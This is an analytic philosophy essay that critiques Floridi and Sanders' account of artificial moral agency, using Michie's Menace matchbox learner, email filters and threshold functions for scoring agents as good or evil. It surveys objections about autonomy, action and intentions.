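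Floridi and Sanders add observables for the three criteria to LoA1 to get a richer level, LoA2. Lucas's main conclusion is that LoA2 is "too artificial and too simple" to be a natural characterisation of morality. But he also holds that there are no natural levels of abstraction. If he is right, every alternative would be artificial too, so artificiality cannot be a particular defect of LoA2. His charge of simplicity is stronger, especially when applied to autonomy.

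### Autonomy without self-government

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for living under one's own laws, and moral philosophers since Kant have used it for a will that sets its own principles. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders said that it normally means self-regulation. The 2004 criterion differs from both, and the table shows how much. Floridi does not count a thermostat as autonomous, although it regulates itself by keeping a room near a set temperature, but he does count a pendulum, which regulates nothing.

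A technical definition of autonomy that departs from ordinary use is a problem only when someone relies on the ordinary meaning, as Floridi occasionally does. In discussing moral cases, he describes his two agents as changing state "in a self-governed way", which is more than having internal transitions. In his 2013 book he says that autonomy gives an agent some independence from its builders, and cites Deep Blue as an example. But an alarm clock has internal transitions and does exactly what its maker intended. If Deep Blue was independent of its programmers, this was because of what it had learnt, which is adaptability.

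A more serious worry is that autonomy amounts only to change that the observer cannot explain. Floridi describes a device that changes colour in response to its surroundings. He counts it as autonomous at a level of abstraction that includes the colour but not the surroundings, and as interactive but not autonomous once observers include the surroundings as an input. The device is the same in both cases, and it counts as autonomous at the higher level only because that level omits the cause of the colour change.

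One could repair the criterion by requiring that a change still count as internal when observers add the relevant outside influences to the level, while the inner workings remain hidden. The colour-changing device would then fail, but a swinging pendulum would pass, as would a filter that reorganises its records overnight without new mail or instructions. The repair uses only comparisons between levels, which the method already allows. It would be imprecise, because nobody can list every outside influence and the word "direct" in the criterion still needs a limit. For example, an alarm that rings at seven is responding to whoever set it the night before, and it seems to ring by itself only because the observer started watching later.

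Even the repaired criterion would not distinguish what an agent does from what merely happens in it, because a person's heartbeat and their decision to leave the room are both internal transitions. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) argue that the three criteria describe behaviour, whereas agency requires action, and that an event is an action only if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it. We can explain why someone drinks a glass of milk by citing their belief that it will quench thirst, but we can't explain a pendulum's movement this way. Floridi would answer that this brings back the mental conditions he set out to do without, and as an argument against him it does assume what he denies. Still, any theory of agents should have some way to distinguish doing from happening.

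Others have tried to narrow the notion without tying it so closely to minds. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier describes an agent as something that things can be "up to". Whether a pendulum swings back is not up to the pendulum, so this criterion excludes the easiest cases, but it is harder to test from outside than an internal transition. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives a graded account, which profiles a system by its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Such a profile describes a system in much more detail than three yes-or-no answers do, but filling it in requires judging whether the system acts for reasons. Floridi and Sanders chose their criteria partly to avoid having to settle such questions first.

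The criteria also leave open where one agent ends and another begins. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents in a way comparable to humans or other organisms, and argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria. Floridi could accept a tentacle as an agent at a level of abstraction that treats the rest of the animal as its environment, much as he accepts both a company and the people who work for it as agents. He would then have to say whether the tentacle, the octopus or both are the source of a harm, which the three criteria do not determine.

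## How one machine is an agent at one level and not at another

In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi discusses Menace at length, though he gives most of his examples only a sentence or two. Donald Michie built Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, from matchboxes and coloured beads. Michie had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and wanted to study machines that learn. By 1960 he was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh with little chance of getting computer time, so he used matchboxes instead. Menace is simple enough to check by hand, so a reader can see exactly what changes when an observer moves from one level of abstraction to another.

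### Boxes and beads

Menace plays noughts and always moves first. It has one matchbox for each position in which it has a choice of move, and positions that differ only by rotation or reflection share a box. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) counts 287 such positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304: one for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. The fifth move needs no box, because only one square is left. If rotated and reflected positions had separate boxes, there would be 2,201 boxes.

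Each bead's colour stands for a square on the board. On each of Menace's turns, the operator finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead at random, and puts a nought on the square for that colour. The beads stay out until the game ends. If Menace loses, the operator does not put them back. If it draws, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and if it wins, with three more.

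The opening box has four beads in each of three colours, which stand for a corner, the middle of an edge and the centre. If Menace opens in a corner, the result of the game changes the box as follows.

| Result | Corner beads | All beads | Chance of a corner next time | Chance of each other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 | 12 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 3/11 (27%) | 4/11 (36%) |
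| Draw | 5 | 13 | 5/13 (38%) | 4/13 (31%) |
| Win | 7 | 15 | 7/15 (47%) | 4/15 (27%) |

Floridi describes the beads as "duplicated" after a draw and "quadruplicated" after a win. Michie's rule adds one bead after a draw and three after a win, so the description fits only if it refers to the single bead that the operator drew. Multiplying all four corner beads would raise the chance of a corner to 8/16 after a draw and 16/24 after a win.

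Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads of each colour: three for the second move, two for the third and one for the fourth. In a fourth-move box with three possible moves, a loss therefore removes the chosen move permanently, while a win raises its chance from 1/3 to 2/3. Michie wanted the chances of late moves to change faster because a late choice probably affects the result more than an early one.

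Floridi says that after enough games Menace cannot make a losing play. Brooks's computer simulation suggests that this depends on the opponent. When the simulated Menace trained against a perfect player, it usually stopped losing to that player after about 200 games, but after 4,000 it still lost 14% of its games against an opponent who moved at random. When it trained for 4,000 games against the random opponent, it lost 72% of its games against the perfect player, hardly better than the 76% it lost with no training. A poor move that happens to beat a random opponent earns three extra beads, which makes Menace more likely to repeat it.

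### One game, many games, open boxes

Floridi describes Menace at three levels, and each adds something to the one before. His verdicts are these:

| Level | What an observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | the board at each turn, and the result | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tournament | the same, for a long series of games | yes | yes | yes | yes |
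| System | the same, together with the boxes, the beads and the operator's written rules | yes | yes | no | no |

At the single-game level, the opponent's crosses are input and Menace's noughts are output, so Menace is interactive. But an observer who watches only one game cannot tell whether Menace would play differently in the next.

On Brooks's figures, an untrained Menace draws about 24% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. If its way of playing never changed, the chance of ten draws in a row would be 0.24 to the tenth power, or less than one in a million. At the tournament level, an observer can see such a run and safely conclude that Menace's rule for choosing moves has changed.

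The results alone would not always be enough to show that Menace had learned, because an opponent can also get worse. Michie reported that Menace was winning most of its games after playing only 220, but Brooks could not reproduce this. He suspects that Michie trained the machine with carefully chosen games and then played rather randomly against it. An observer at the tournament level can avoid this problem by comparing the moves Menace makes from the same position early and late in the series.

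At the system level, the boxes are open and the rules are on the table. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of beads for the three moves in a box. The chance of the first move is then:

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

This formula is the same in the first game and the last. The bead counts change, but they are now observables, and so part of Menace's state. At the tournament level, an observer saw the chance of a corner opening rise from 1/3 to 7/15 with nothing on the board to explain it, and concluded that the rule had changed. At the system level, an observer can see that the chance rose because three beads were added to a box. Floridi concludes that Menace is not adaptable at this level, because the apparent change of rule was only a change of state.

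An observer who moves from the single game to the tournament gains information that reveals Menace as an agent. Menace stops counting as an agent at the system level because the observer now knows the mechanism, and that particular kind of knowledge removes adaptability as Floridi defines it. His example therefore does not support the general claim that agency is a product of ignorance.

Brooks, by contrast, does not treat an explanation of how Menace learns as a reason to deny that it does. He likes Menace as an introduction to machine learning because everything about it is open to view. He imagines an operator called Alan, who looks up each position in a printed table and follows instructions that leave no room for judgement. Brooks says that the combination of Alan's rule-following and the changing contents of the boxes learns the game. This seems closer to how people normally speak,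 since a biologist who discovered how a rat's brain stores the layout of a maze would not say that the rat had learnt nothing.

Floridi could agree that Menace improves at every level and insist that "adaptable" is a technical term. But whether Menace is adaptable in that sense depends on what counts as its rule, as with the mail filter's threshold, and he is inconsistent about this. Before he introduces the three levels, he says that Menace's rule evolves as the contents of the boxes do, but at the system level he treats it as fixed.

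### Whether Menace acts by itself

Floridi counts Menace as autonomous at all three levels. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* describes autonomy as the ability to change state "without stimulus", but after its opening move Menace does nothing until its opponent has played.

Even the opening move, which no cross precedes, is an external transition, because somebody has to start the game and the move puts a nought on the board, which is output. Updating the beads is also external, because Menace cannot recognise three in a row. In Brooks's version, the human opponent decides who has won and tells Alan, so the update responds to a signal from outside.

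Floridi hints at another reason when he remarks that Menace's choice of move appears non-deterministic. But something can behave randomly and still need a stimulus to act, just as a die lands unpredictably but only when somebody throws it. Floridi does not count a thermostat as autonomous, and it is hard to see why picking its settings at random would make it so.

Dividing Menace's turn into smaller steps is a weak defence of its autonomy. The operator reads the board, a bead falls out, and a nought goes down, and the middle step by itself neither takes input nor yields output. But a vending machine also has such steps between the coin and the can. In any case, the bead is visible only at the system level, so the defence makes Menace autonomous only at a level where it is not adaptable.

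Michie's next version was a program for a Pegasus 2 computer that played both sides of the game, at about a game a second. If the system is the whole program, it is autonomous, because it changes state constantly with no outside player. But it is not adaptable, because during a run it has no interactions that could change its rules. If the system is only the half that plays noughts, the other half's moves count as interactions, so it is adaptable. But it is not autonomous, because it once again waits for its opponent. Neither boundary gives the system all three properties.

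On a strict reading, then, Menace is not an agent at any of the three levels. The example still illustrates adaptability, since what an observer can say about Menace's rule depends on whether the observer can see the beads. To make Menace an agent at the tournament level, Floridi would need a version that did something between games, for example by reviewing its old games and adjusting its own beads.

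His other example of the same pattern has a similar weakness. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in ways that could lead to fractures. Floridi says that the paint is autonomous but not an agent if observers record only its electrical properties, becomes an agent if they also record the vibrations, and stops being one if they add a model of how the paint works. It is hard to accept that recording the vibrations makes the paint an agent. He argues that the vibrations are input to which the paint "adapts its state", but changing state in response to input is interactivity, not adaptability. The paint should also lose its autonomy once observers record the vibrations, just as the colour-changing device did when they recorded its surroundings.

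### The email filter and the company

Floridi applies the tournament level to everyday software. His example is an email filter that learns its user's preferences and lets the user review its decisions at any time. He counts the filter as an agent at a level that includes all the incoming and filtered mail but leaves out the algorithm. The filter closely resembles Menace, with messages in place of positions and the user's corrections in place of wins and losses. The same mail can also provide the numbers for scoring the filter as good or evil.

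The level needs more observables than Floridi lists. If the filter starts to let through a newsletter that it used to bin, someone who sees only the two streams of mail knows that the rule has changed but not why. The user may have corrected the filter, or the supplier may have sent out a new version. Both are interactions that change the rule, so the filter counts as adaptable in either case. But anyone deciding whether to blame the engineer needs to know whether the filter learnt from its user or the engineer rewrote it. Recording corrections and updates as separate observables would distinguish the two cases without revealing the algorithm.

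The doubt about autonomy also applies to a simple filter, which does nothing until a message or a correction arrives, but not to a filter that retrains itself overnight.

Floridi says that a company, at a suitable level of abstraction, interacts with its employees, its own substructures and other organisations, makes internally determined changes of state, and adapts its strategies for making decisions. The inclusion of employees is puzzling. An agent interacts with its environment, so if a company interacts with its employees, they are outside it. When its directors vote to close a factory, the company is then only responding to them, and it is difficult to find anything it does by itself.

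A better level would place the staff inside the company and leave customers, suppliers and rivals outside. At that level, a supermarket chain interacts when it buys stock. It changes state autonomously when its board replaces a manager without outside prompting. It adapts if, after losing customers, it switches from matching its rivals' prices to setting prices from its own costs.

A company's adaptability is also harder to remove than Menace's by changing the level of abstraction. The rules for operating Menace cover every step, including how the beads change, so once an observer has read them, no change in its play requires a new rule. A company's handbook does not specify how its directors will rewrite it, so someone who had read every procedure and memo would still see the company adopt ways of deciding that no earlier procedure required. Its adaptability would disappear only at a level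 that included fixed rules for the behaviour of its people, and nobody has such a description. If both are agents, the company is the more secure example, although Floridi gives it much less space.

### Software with hidden code

If a learning program is an agent at one level and not at another, someone has to choose which level to use. For modern software, Floridi chooses the user's level. He says the system level was appropriate for early software because users could read the code and inspect the program's entire state. Makers of later software nearly always bar users from the code. Floridi argues that the appropriate level for such software leaves out the code, as the tournament level does for Menace, and that a program that learns is an agent at that level. He adds that the moral accountability of programs became a critical issue only when such software appeared.

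He is right about what users can observe. Someone with an email filter has to predict and correct it from how it sorts mail, and a level that includes unreadable code would not help them do that. But a level that suits the user may not suit other people with a legitimate interest in what the program does. The maker has the code, and a court might order the maker to produce it after a serious harm. Designers normally work at the system level, and *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own programming could ever become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. The fact that users cannot see the code does not answer that question.

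Suppose that a maker sells a filter with secret code and gives away an identical version with the code published. Both versions discard the same job offer, and both users miss the deadline. By Floridi's reasoning, the first filter is an agent under its appropriate description and the second is not, although they did the same thing. The first would also stop being an agent if the maker published its code. Floridi can say that this is no contradiction, because agency is relative to a level. But even if the choice of level is not arbitrary in general, secrecy seems a poor basis for it when the question is moral.

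Software can also be partly open. A maker may publish a program's code but keep private the data it has learnt. This is like handing over the operator's instructions for Menace but keeping the boxes shut. An observer would know that Menace learns by a fixed procedure, but could not tell which move was now likely. Floridi says a program is not adaptable if one *observes* that its transition rule is a consequence of its state. Here the observer could infer this but not observe it, so his three levels don't settle the case.

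A better reason for preferring the user's level is that full access to a program may not help anyone understand what it will do. Brooks's simulated Menace adjusts 1,087 bead counts, and after 4,000 games it sometimes had more than 35,000 beads. Someone who wanted to know whether it could defend against a particular trap would learn more by playing against it than by counting the beads. This reason applies equally to secret and published code, so the two filters that lost the job offer would be judged the same way.

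It would, however, require Floridi to give up part of his historical account. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that learnt by adjusting the weights it gave to more than thirty measures of a position. By 1961 the program had beaten the Connecticut state champion. Samuel had written the code himself, but watching the program play was probably still the best way to find out how good it had become.

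## How an agent's actions are scored as good or evil

Samuel's draughts program may count as an agent, but nobody would call it good or evil for taking a piece. In his 2014 chapter, Floridi calls an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and he calls an agent a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action.

Floridi presents this as a moderate principle that takes no side between judging actions by their results and by the agent's intentions. It is less neutral than it looks, because it includes some programs only if evil means something like damage to a patient, as it did for Floridi and Sanders in 2001. For someone who thinks that harm without intention is only a misfortune, a program cannot cause moral evil, so the principle excludes every program.

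The word "can" also has to exclude remote possibilities. Otherwise every agent is a moral agent, since even a draughts program might keep its user from noticing a fire. Floridi must mean something narrower, because he says that Menace becomes morally charged only "with a little contrivance". He counts a hospital thermostat as morally charged because its level of abstraction includes the patients' well-being. By that reasoning, a modeller could remove the thermostat's moral charge by leaving well-being out of the level, even though the thermostat would affect the patients in the same way.

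### H and W

Floridi applies the principle to an imaginary hospital. Observers watch through a security camera at LoA2, the level that shows how interactive, autonomous and adaptable each thing is. They see two agents, H and W, record a patient's condition, adjust the room temperature using old and new information, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient and W cures her (presumably in separate versions of the story). One is a human and the other is an artificial agent. Floridi doesn't say which is which, though the initials suggest a human and a webbot. He says that a reader who can't tell the difference will agree that some artificial agents are moral agents.

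The story shows only that if moral agency depends solely on the observables at LoA2, then H and W are both moral agents or neither is. An aspirin tablet and a poison tablet can look the same on camera, but nobody would infer that they have the same effect. The film cannot show whether moral agency is visible, like a tablet's colour, or hidden, like its chemistry. It also gives no reason to conclude that both H and W are moral agents rather than that neither is. Most readers will call the human a moral agent because they already think that humans are, and they may think so because of things that the camera leaves out. Lucas's objection in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* that LoA2 is too simple has some force here. The story also doesn't show that any machine could do what W does, since Floridi stipulates it.

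It is fair to ask anyone who counts the human as a moral agent but excludes the machine to name the feature that makes the difference. Answering "it is a machine" only restates the conclusion. Floridi considers goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility as candidates.

Oddly, his principle doesn't require W and H to look alike. If W had wheels and a flashing light, and nobody could mistake it for a nurse, it would still be an agent that had done a patient good. Being able to tell W from H would therefore be no evidence that W isn't a moral agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* does treat a visible difference as such evidence. It argues that if an agent runs on a table of rules that nothing can modify, the designer can distinguish it from a human, and concludes that the agent is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The conclusion seems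 right, but Floridi could reach it more directly, because an agent whose rules nothing can modify fails the test of adaptability.

### A function and a tolerance

The principle determines which agents are open to moral scoring. To produce the score, Floridi uses a threshold function. Suppose that a level has the observables x₁, …, xₙ. The threshold function f takes a value for each of them and returns a single value, in practice usually a number. People agree in advance on a tolerance, τ. At that level, the agent is morally good if

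f(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t)) ≤ τ at every time t

and evil if f exceeds τ at some time.

Floridi derives this from the "level function", which he and Sanders introduced in *Entropy structures*, part of a paper they published in 1999. The function gives every state of a system a number. ("Level" here is unrelated to levels of abstraction.) A higher number means more entropy, in Floridi's moral sense of the word, and so a worse state. In *Entropy-changing actions*, Floridi and Sanders then classify actions by how they change this number. An action is good if it never raises the number, evil if it can raise it from at least one starting state, and benign if it always leaves it the same. The printed definition of evil has ≤ where it needs <, so an action that changes nothing counts as good, evil and benign. The 2001 wording, which requires the later state to be "greater", avoids this.

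The threshold function replaces the comparison of before and after with a fixed limit, which changes some of the verdicts. If the tolerance is 10, for example, an agent that moves the value from 2 to 9 counts as good even though it has made things much worse, and one that improves the value greatly, from 30 to 12, counts as evil. An agent that does nothing is good if the value happens to stay below 10. The 1999 definitions, with the sign corrected, handle these cases better because they classify the first change as evil, the second as good, and inaction as benign.

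### Counting a filter's mistakes

An email filter can make two kinds of mistake: it can bin a message that its user should have received, or let through one that it should have binned. *Webbot*, an example from the 1999 paper, defines the filter's level function as the number of both kinds added together. A perfect filter scores 0, and any mistake counts as evil. By 2014 Floridi thought this unrealistic for a filter that keeps adapting, and proposed a maximum percentage of mistakes instead. If B is the number of messages wrongly binned, P the number wrongly passed and N the number received, then

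f = 100 × (B + P) / N

Suppose the tolerance is 2% and the filter receives 1,000 messages. The filter is good if it makes 15 mistakes (1.5%) and evil if it makes 25 (2.5%). Under the older rule, it would be evil in both cases.

The definition requires the score to stay within the tolerance at all times, which is a problem for agents that learn. If someone recalculates the error rate after each message, a mistake on the tenth message makes it at least 10%, and any mistake in the first 49 puts it over the 2% limit. A learning filter tends to make its mistakes early, so nearly every such filter would count as evil, however much it later improved. Allowing a learning period or counting in batches could avoid this. But with batches of 1,000, a filter could make 30 mistakes in a row and still pass, if 15 fell at the end of one batch and 15 at the start of the next.

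The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If one filter bins 15 job offers out of 1,000 messages and another lets through 25 adverts out of 1,000, the first is good and the second is evil, although most people would much rather have the second. If each wrongly binned message counted as ten mistakes, the scores would be 15% and 2.5%, and a tolerance of 5% would reverse the verdicts. Floridi's definition allows such weights but includes no method for choosing them.

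The 1999 paper contains two other ways to compare the filters. In the finer ordering given in *Webbot*, one filter's record is at least as bad as another's only if it includes all the same mistakes. The two filters here made different mistakes, so neither ranks as worse. This avoids the wrong verdict by giving no verdict at all. *Combining entropy structures* describes a "lexical" ordering, which compares two states by one measure and uses a second only to break ties. If wrongly binned messages come first, the filter that lost the job offers is worse, as it should be. But a filter that binned one wanted newsletter would also be worse than a filter that binned nothing wrongly and let through ten thousand adverts. (The printed formula again has ≤ where it needs <, and as it stands the second measure never breaks a tie.)

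### One bad action, or too many

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* counts an agent as evil if it violates its threshold even once. This rule does not fit a percentage threshold, such as the filter's 2% error tolerance, very well, because binning a message is a single action and has no error rate. If the threshold applies to each message separately, one mistake makes the filter evil and the 2% tolerance has no effect. If it applies to the filter's whole record, no single action can violate it on its own.

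If an action violates the threshold when it pushes the total over the limit, a filter could become evil through its least harmful mistake. Suppose the filter is allowed 20 mistakes in 1,000 messages. The first 20 might all be blocked job offers, and the filter would still be good until the 21st, which might be an advert that got through.

It seems better to score actions and agents separately. In 2001, Floridi and Sanders said that an agent is wicked overall if the "preponderance" of its actions or intentional states is evil. Because an agent may have infinitely many of these, they saw that the judgement has to cover either a limited period or a forecast of what the agent will probably do. An error rate over 1,000 messages covers a limited period, with a much stricter limit than a majority. If actions and agents are scored separately, a filter with a 1.5% error rate would be a good filter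 that had done 15 bad things. People talk in roughly the same way about a competent nurse who sometimes makes mistakes.

The comparison fails for grave harms, since nobody would call a nurse good if she murdered even one patient in a thousand. The strict rule of 2004 gives the right answer in such cases, but it would make every human evil if it were applied to minor faults, along with every program that learns by trial and error. Floridi could use the strict rule for some harms and a rate for others, but somebody would first have to decide which harms belong in each group.

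### One thermostat, two patients

Another of Floridi's worked cases is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature. Whether or not this device is really an agent, its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, and the thermostat is good if it keeps that distance within an agreed tolerance.

Several measures count as distances, and Floridi doesn't specify one. The choice matters when there is more than one patient. Suppose doctors rate each patient's well-being in points and set a desired score for each. The table compares two invented outcomes by how far each patient falls short of the desired score.

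| Outcome | Patient 1 falls short by | Patient 2 falls short by | Straight-line distance | Sum | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are a little cold | 8 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| One bears all of it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squares, so the first outcome scores √(64 + 36) = 10, the same as the second. With a tolerance of 10, the thermostat is good in both cases, and the score doesn't show that one patient bears all the harm in the second. The second outcome is better if the shortfalls are added and worse if only the largest one counts. Choosing between these measures means deciding how much it matters that harm falls on one person, a question philosophers have long debated.

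The straight-line distance gives stranger results with more patients. If a hundred patients each fall short by 2 points, the distance is 20 and the thermostat counts as evil. If one patient falls short by 10 points and the other 99 are exactly as they should be, the distance is 10 and the thermostat counts as good.

The "product" ordering in *Combining entropy structures* counts one outcome as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for each patient. Neither outcome in the table meets this condition, so the ordering does not rank them. It also does not give a single number to compare with a single tolerance. A hospital could instead set a separate limit for each patient, which seems the most sensible option.

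The score may also reflect changes the thermostat did not cause. If a patient catches pneumonia from a visitor, her well-being drops, the distance exceeds the tolerance, and the thermostat counts as evil even if it kept the room at the ideal temperature. Floridi says that the thermostat's *output* has to maintain the patients' well-being, which suggests that he has causes in mind, but the function measures only the patients' resulting well-being. To find out whether the thermostat was the source of the harm, someone would have to ask how the patient would have fared at a different temperature. In this theory, being accountable for a harm means being its source, so a bad score cannot establish accountability.

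### Where the values come from

Floridi says a formula gives the threshold function for artificial agents, while people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. But the job offers and the two patients show that choosing the formula also takes ethical judgement. Floridi and Sanders (1999) had acknowledged this more openly in *Entropy-based Information Ethics*. They called the evaluation of what happens in cyberspace "naturally subjective" and warned that the notion of entropy could become circular unless someone first decided what counts as good and bad structure.

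*Breaking a windscreen*, another example from the 1999 paper, shows how much depends on that decision. A child at a rubbish tip throws a stone through the windscreen of a car. The act is evil if the level function reflects the windscreen's intrinsic worth as an object, but good if it reflects what the windscreen could become through recycling. Floridi and Sanders call their own treatment "absurdly naïve", partly because it leaves out whether the child meant to break anything. They say they would want to judge an accident differently. The threshold function of 2014 doesn't include intentions in any of Floridi's examples either.

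At the end of the paper, Floridi and Sanders (1999) say that choosing the structure takes subjective judgement, and that rigorous reasoning then shows how an action affects it. This is reasonable. People choose a speed limit, and whether a car exceeded it is then a matter of fact. The method cannot establish which weights are right, but it can clarify a disagreement, since two people arguing about a filter may find that they agree about its mistakes and differ only over the weights.

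The thresholds for people and companies often have no numerical values. Floridi doubts that anyone can fully quantify them for human beings, and says that various forms of consensus usually determine them. For companies, he lists criteria including equal opportunity, good working conditions, value for customers and shareholders, and honesty towards other firms. He admits that nobody has quantified these. A company can still behave well or badly by these standards, but the definition with f and τ does not yet apply to it.

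### A game program that must not lose

Floridi admits that his moral example for Menace is contrived. A company sells a computer game whose opponent is a program like Menace, and it hides how simple the program is. The program behaves unethically if and only if it loses a game after a sufficient learning period, because players would then win too easily and the product might fail. For a program that starts in state M, let T(M) be the number of games after which it never loses again, and let T₀(M) be the agreed limit on that number. The program is ethical if T(M) ≤ T₀(M).

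Floridi calls T₀ the threshold function, but he defines T as the function and T₀ as the tolerance. A larger problem is that T(M) depends on the whole future. If the limit is 500 games, a loss in game 501 proves the program unethical, but no number of wins and draws could prove it ethical by observation alone. The result also depends on the opponent. Even after long training against a perfect player, Brooks's simulated Menace lost some games to an opponent who moved at random, so a program could be ethical with expert customers and unethical with careless ones.

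Losing at noughts and crosses also does not seem unethical. The only harm Floridi mentions is commercial, and it falls on the seller. A parent might prefer a program that sometimes let a child win, and could write an equally precise threshold that the program would fail if it never lost. A threshold could also require a fridge to keep milk below five degrees. Since a threshold function can express a product specification as well as a moral standard, the moral content has to come from Floridi's starting principle, which concerns whether an action can cause good or evil to anyone.

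## Whether a moral agent needs goals, intentions or free will

Critics who would count the human in Floridi's hospital story as a moral agent, but not the machine, can point to three things that LoA2 leaves out: goals, intentional states and freedom. Intentional states are mental states about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Floridi and Sanders considered these objections in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, and Floridi returned to them in his 2014 chapter. He rejects all three and suspects that people who raise them really mean that nobody can hold a machine responsible.

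### Goals

Floridi's reply about goals is short:

1. If goals made the difference between H and W, an observer who could also see goal-directed behaviour would be able to tell them apart.
2. Artificial agents can show goal-directed behaviour and improve it, so adding it to LoA2 would not help the observer.
3. Goals therefore do not make the difference.

He could have made goals a fourth criterion, but he leaves them out so that the theory can also cover groups and institutions.

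The reply works if a goal is just a state that a system steers towards, since a chess program has goals in that sense. But critics usually mean more than that. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms cannot judge whether the objective their makers gave them is worth pursuing. She describes American for-profit colleges that sell expensive and nearly worthless diplomas. Their algorithms target people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. A human recruiter might decide that this was wrong and resign, but the algorithm cannot.

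Floridi could add another observable, namely whether an agent ever abandons an assigned goal for a moral reason. But a mail filter would fail this test, and an observer might be able to tell H from W by waiting for one of them to object. Premise 2 would then be true only if somebody had built a machine that could object, and adding the observable doesn't show that anybody has.

Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. As a claim about behaviour, this was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because users of language models often change a model's answer by arguing with it. Her deeper claim is that a machine never responds to a reason *as* a reason, and changes in a model's answers do not show whether that is true.

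### Intentions that nobody can see

According to the objection from intentional states, a moral agent must want or mean to act as it does, and be aware of what it is doing. Floridi calls such states a "nice but unnecessary condition" of moral agency. He runs together two arguments for this, which are better kept apart. One concerns access:

1. Requiring intentional states presupposes privileged access to them, either from a God's-eye view or through introspection.
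2. Nobody can easily guarantee such access in practice.
3. Whether something is a moral agent should therefore depend only on what observers can see at a stated level, and not on its intentional states.

The other argument concerns what moral agency is:

1. A moral agent is an agent capable of action that can cause moral good or evil.
2. An agent can cause good or evil without having intentional states. Floridi points out that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could still regard people as sources of welfare and harm if they were "mere zombies".
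3. Moral agency therefore does not require intentional states, though responsibility does.

The argument from access is weak because, as Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object, something can be hard to know about and still be real. Nobody directly feels another person's pain, but pain matters a great deal in moral judgement. Intentions are similar. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose, a camera may not show whether she meant to, but investigators can still ask whether she altered the label or stood to inherit money. If they never find out, they should be slow to accuse her, but murder is still different from a mistake even when they can't tell which happened.

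The argument also fits badly with the rest of Floridi's theory. He keeps intentional states as a condition of responsibility, but if they are too hidden to help decide who is an agent, they should also be too hidden to help decide whom to blame. Nor does the method itself exclude intentions, since an observable need not be something anyone can see or measure. A level of abstraction could include the observable "meant to harm the patient", with the values yes and no.

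*Do others mind?* (2021) applies the argument from access more consistently. It objects that requiring internal states for moral agency runs into the problem of other minds, the difficulty of knowing that anyone else has a mind. It proposes a functionalist alternative, which defines agency by what a thing does. But it also concludes that a machine might one day be *responsible* when no human is. Floridi does not want that conclusion, so he has to rely on his other argument. That argument is valid, and premise 2 is plausible if "evil" covers serious harm, but most of the critics reject premise 1.

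### Behaviour and action

The philosopher Himma makes claims about agency that he considers fairly uncontroversial. Agents are intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs are agents in this sense, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent must also be accountable for its behaviour, which Himma says requires two capacities.

On Himma's account, a moral agent needs two capacities, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry does not freely choose what he does next. Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities: having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. He thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that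 can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, so he could accept much of Himma's argument as an account of responsibility. But he can't treat the contrast between dogs and trees as a point about responsibility, because Himma distinguishes what a dog does from what happens in a tree without thinking that dogs are morally accountable. If Himma is right, Floridi's criteria leave out something that any kind of agency requires, moral or not.

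On the usual view, an action needs a mental cause. Floridi's criteria for agency don't require one, so Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri say that he mistakes behaviour for action. One of their examples is a program that screens job applicants. Its decisions may have serious moral consequences, but this doesn't show that it understands justice or harm. Brey (2014) notes that even some things people do, such as breathing, are not actions, although breathing can satisfy Floridi's test of autonomy.

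Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri expect Floridi's defenders to call the demand for mental states a human-centred prejudice. They reply that the demand comes from analysing the concept of action. But philosophers do not all agree on that analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the view that mental states cause actions the standard theory, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. The critics therefore can't refute Floridi just by appealing to the meaning of "agent".

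The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), locates the missing ingredient more precisely. Drawing on contemporary theories of action, she gives five conditions that behaviour must meet to be open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
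4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, which it can help or harm.

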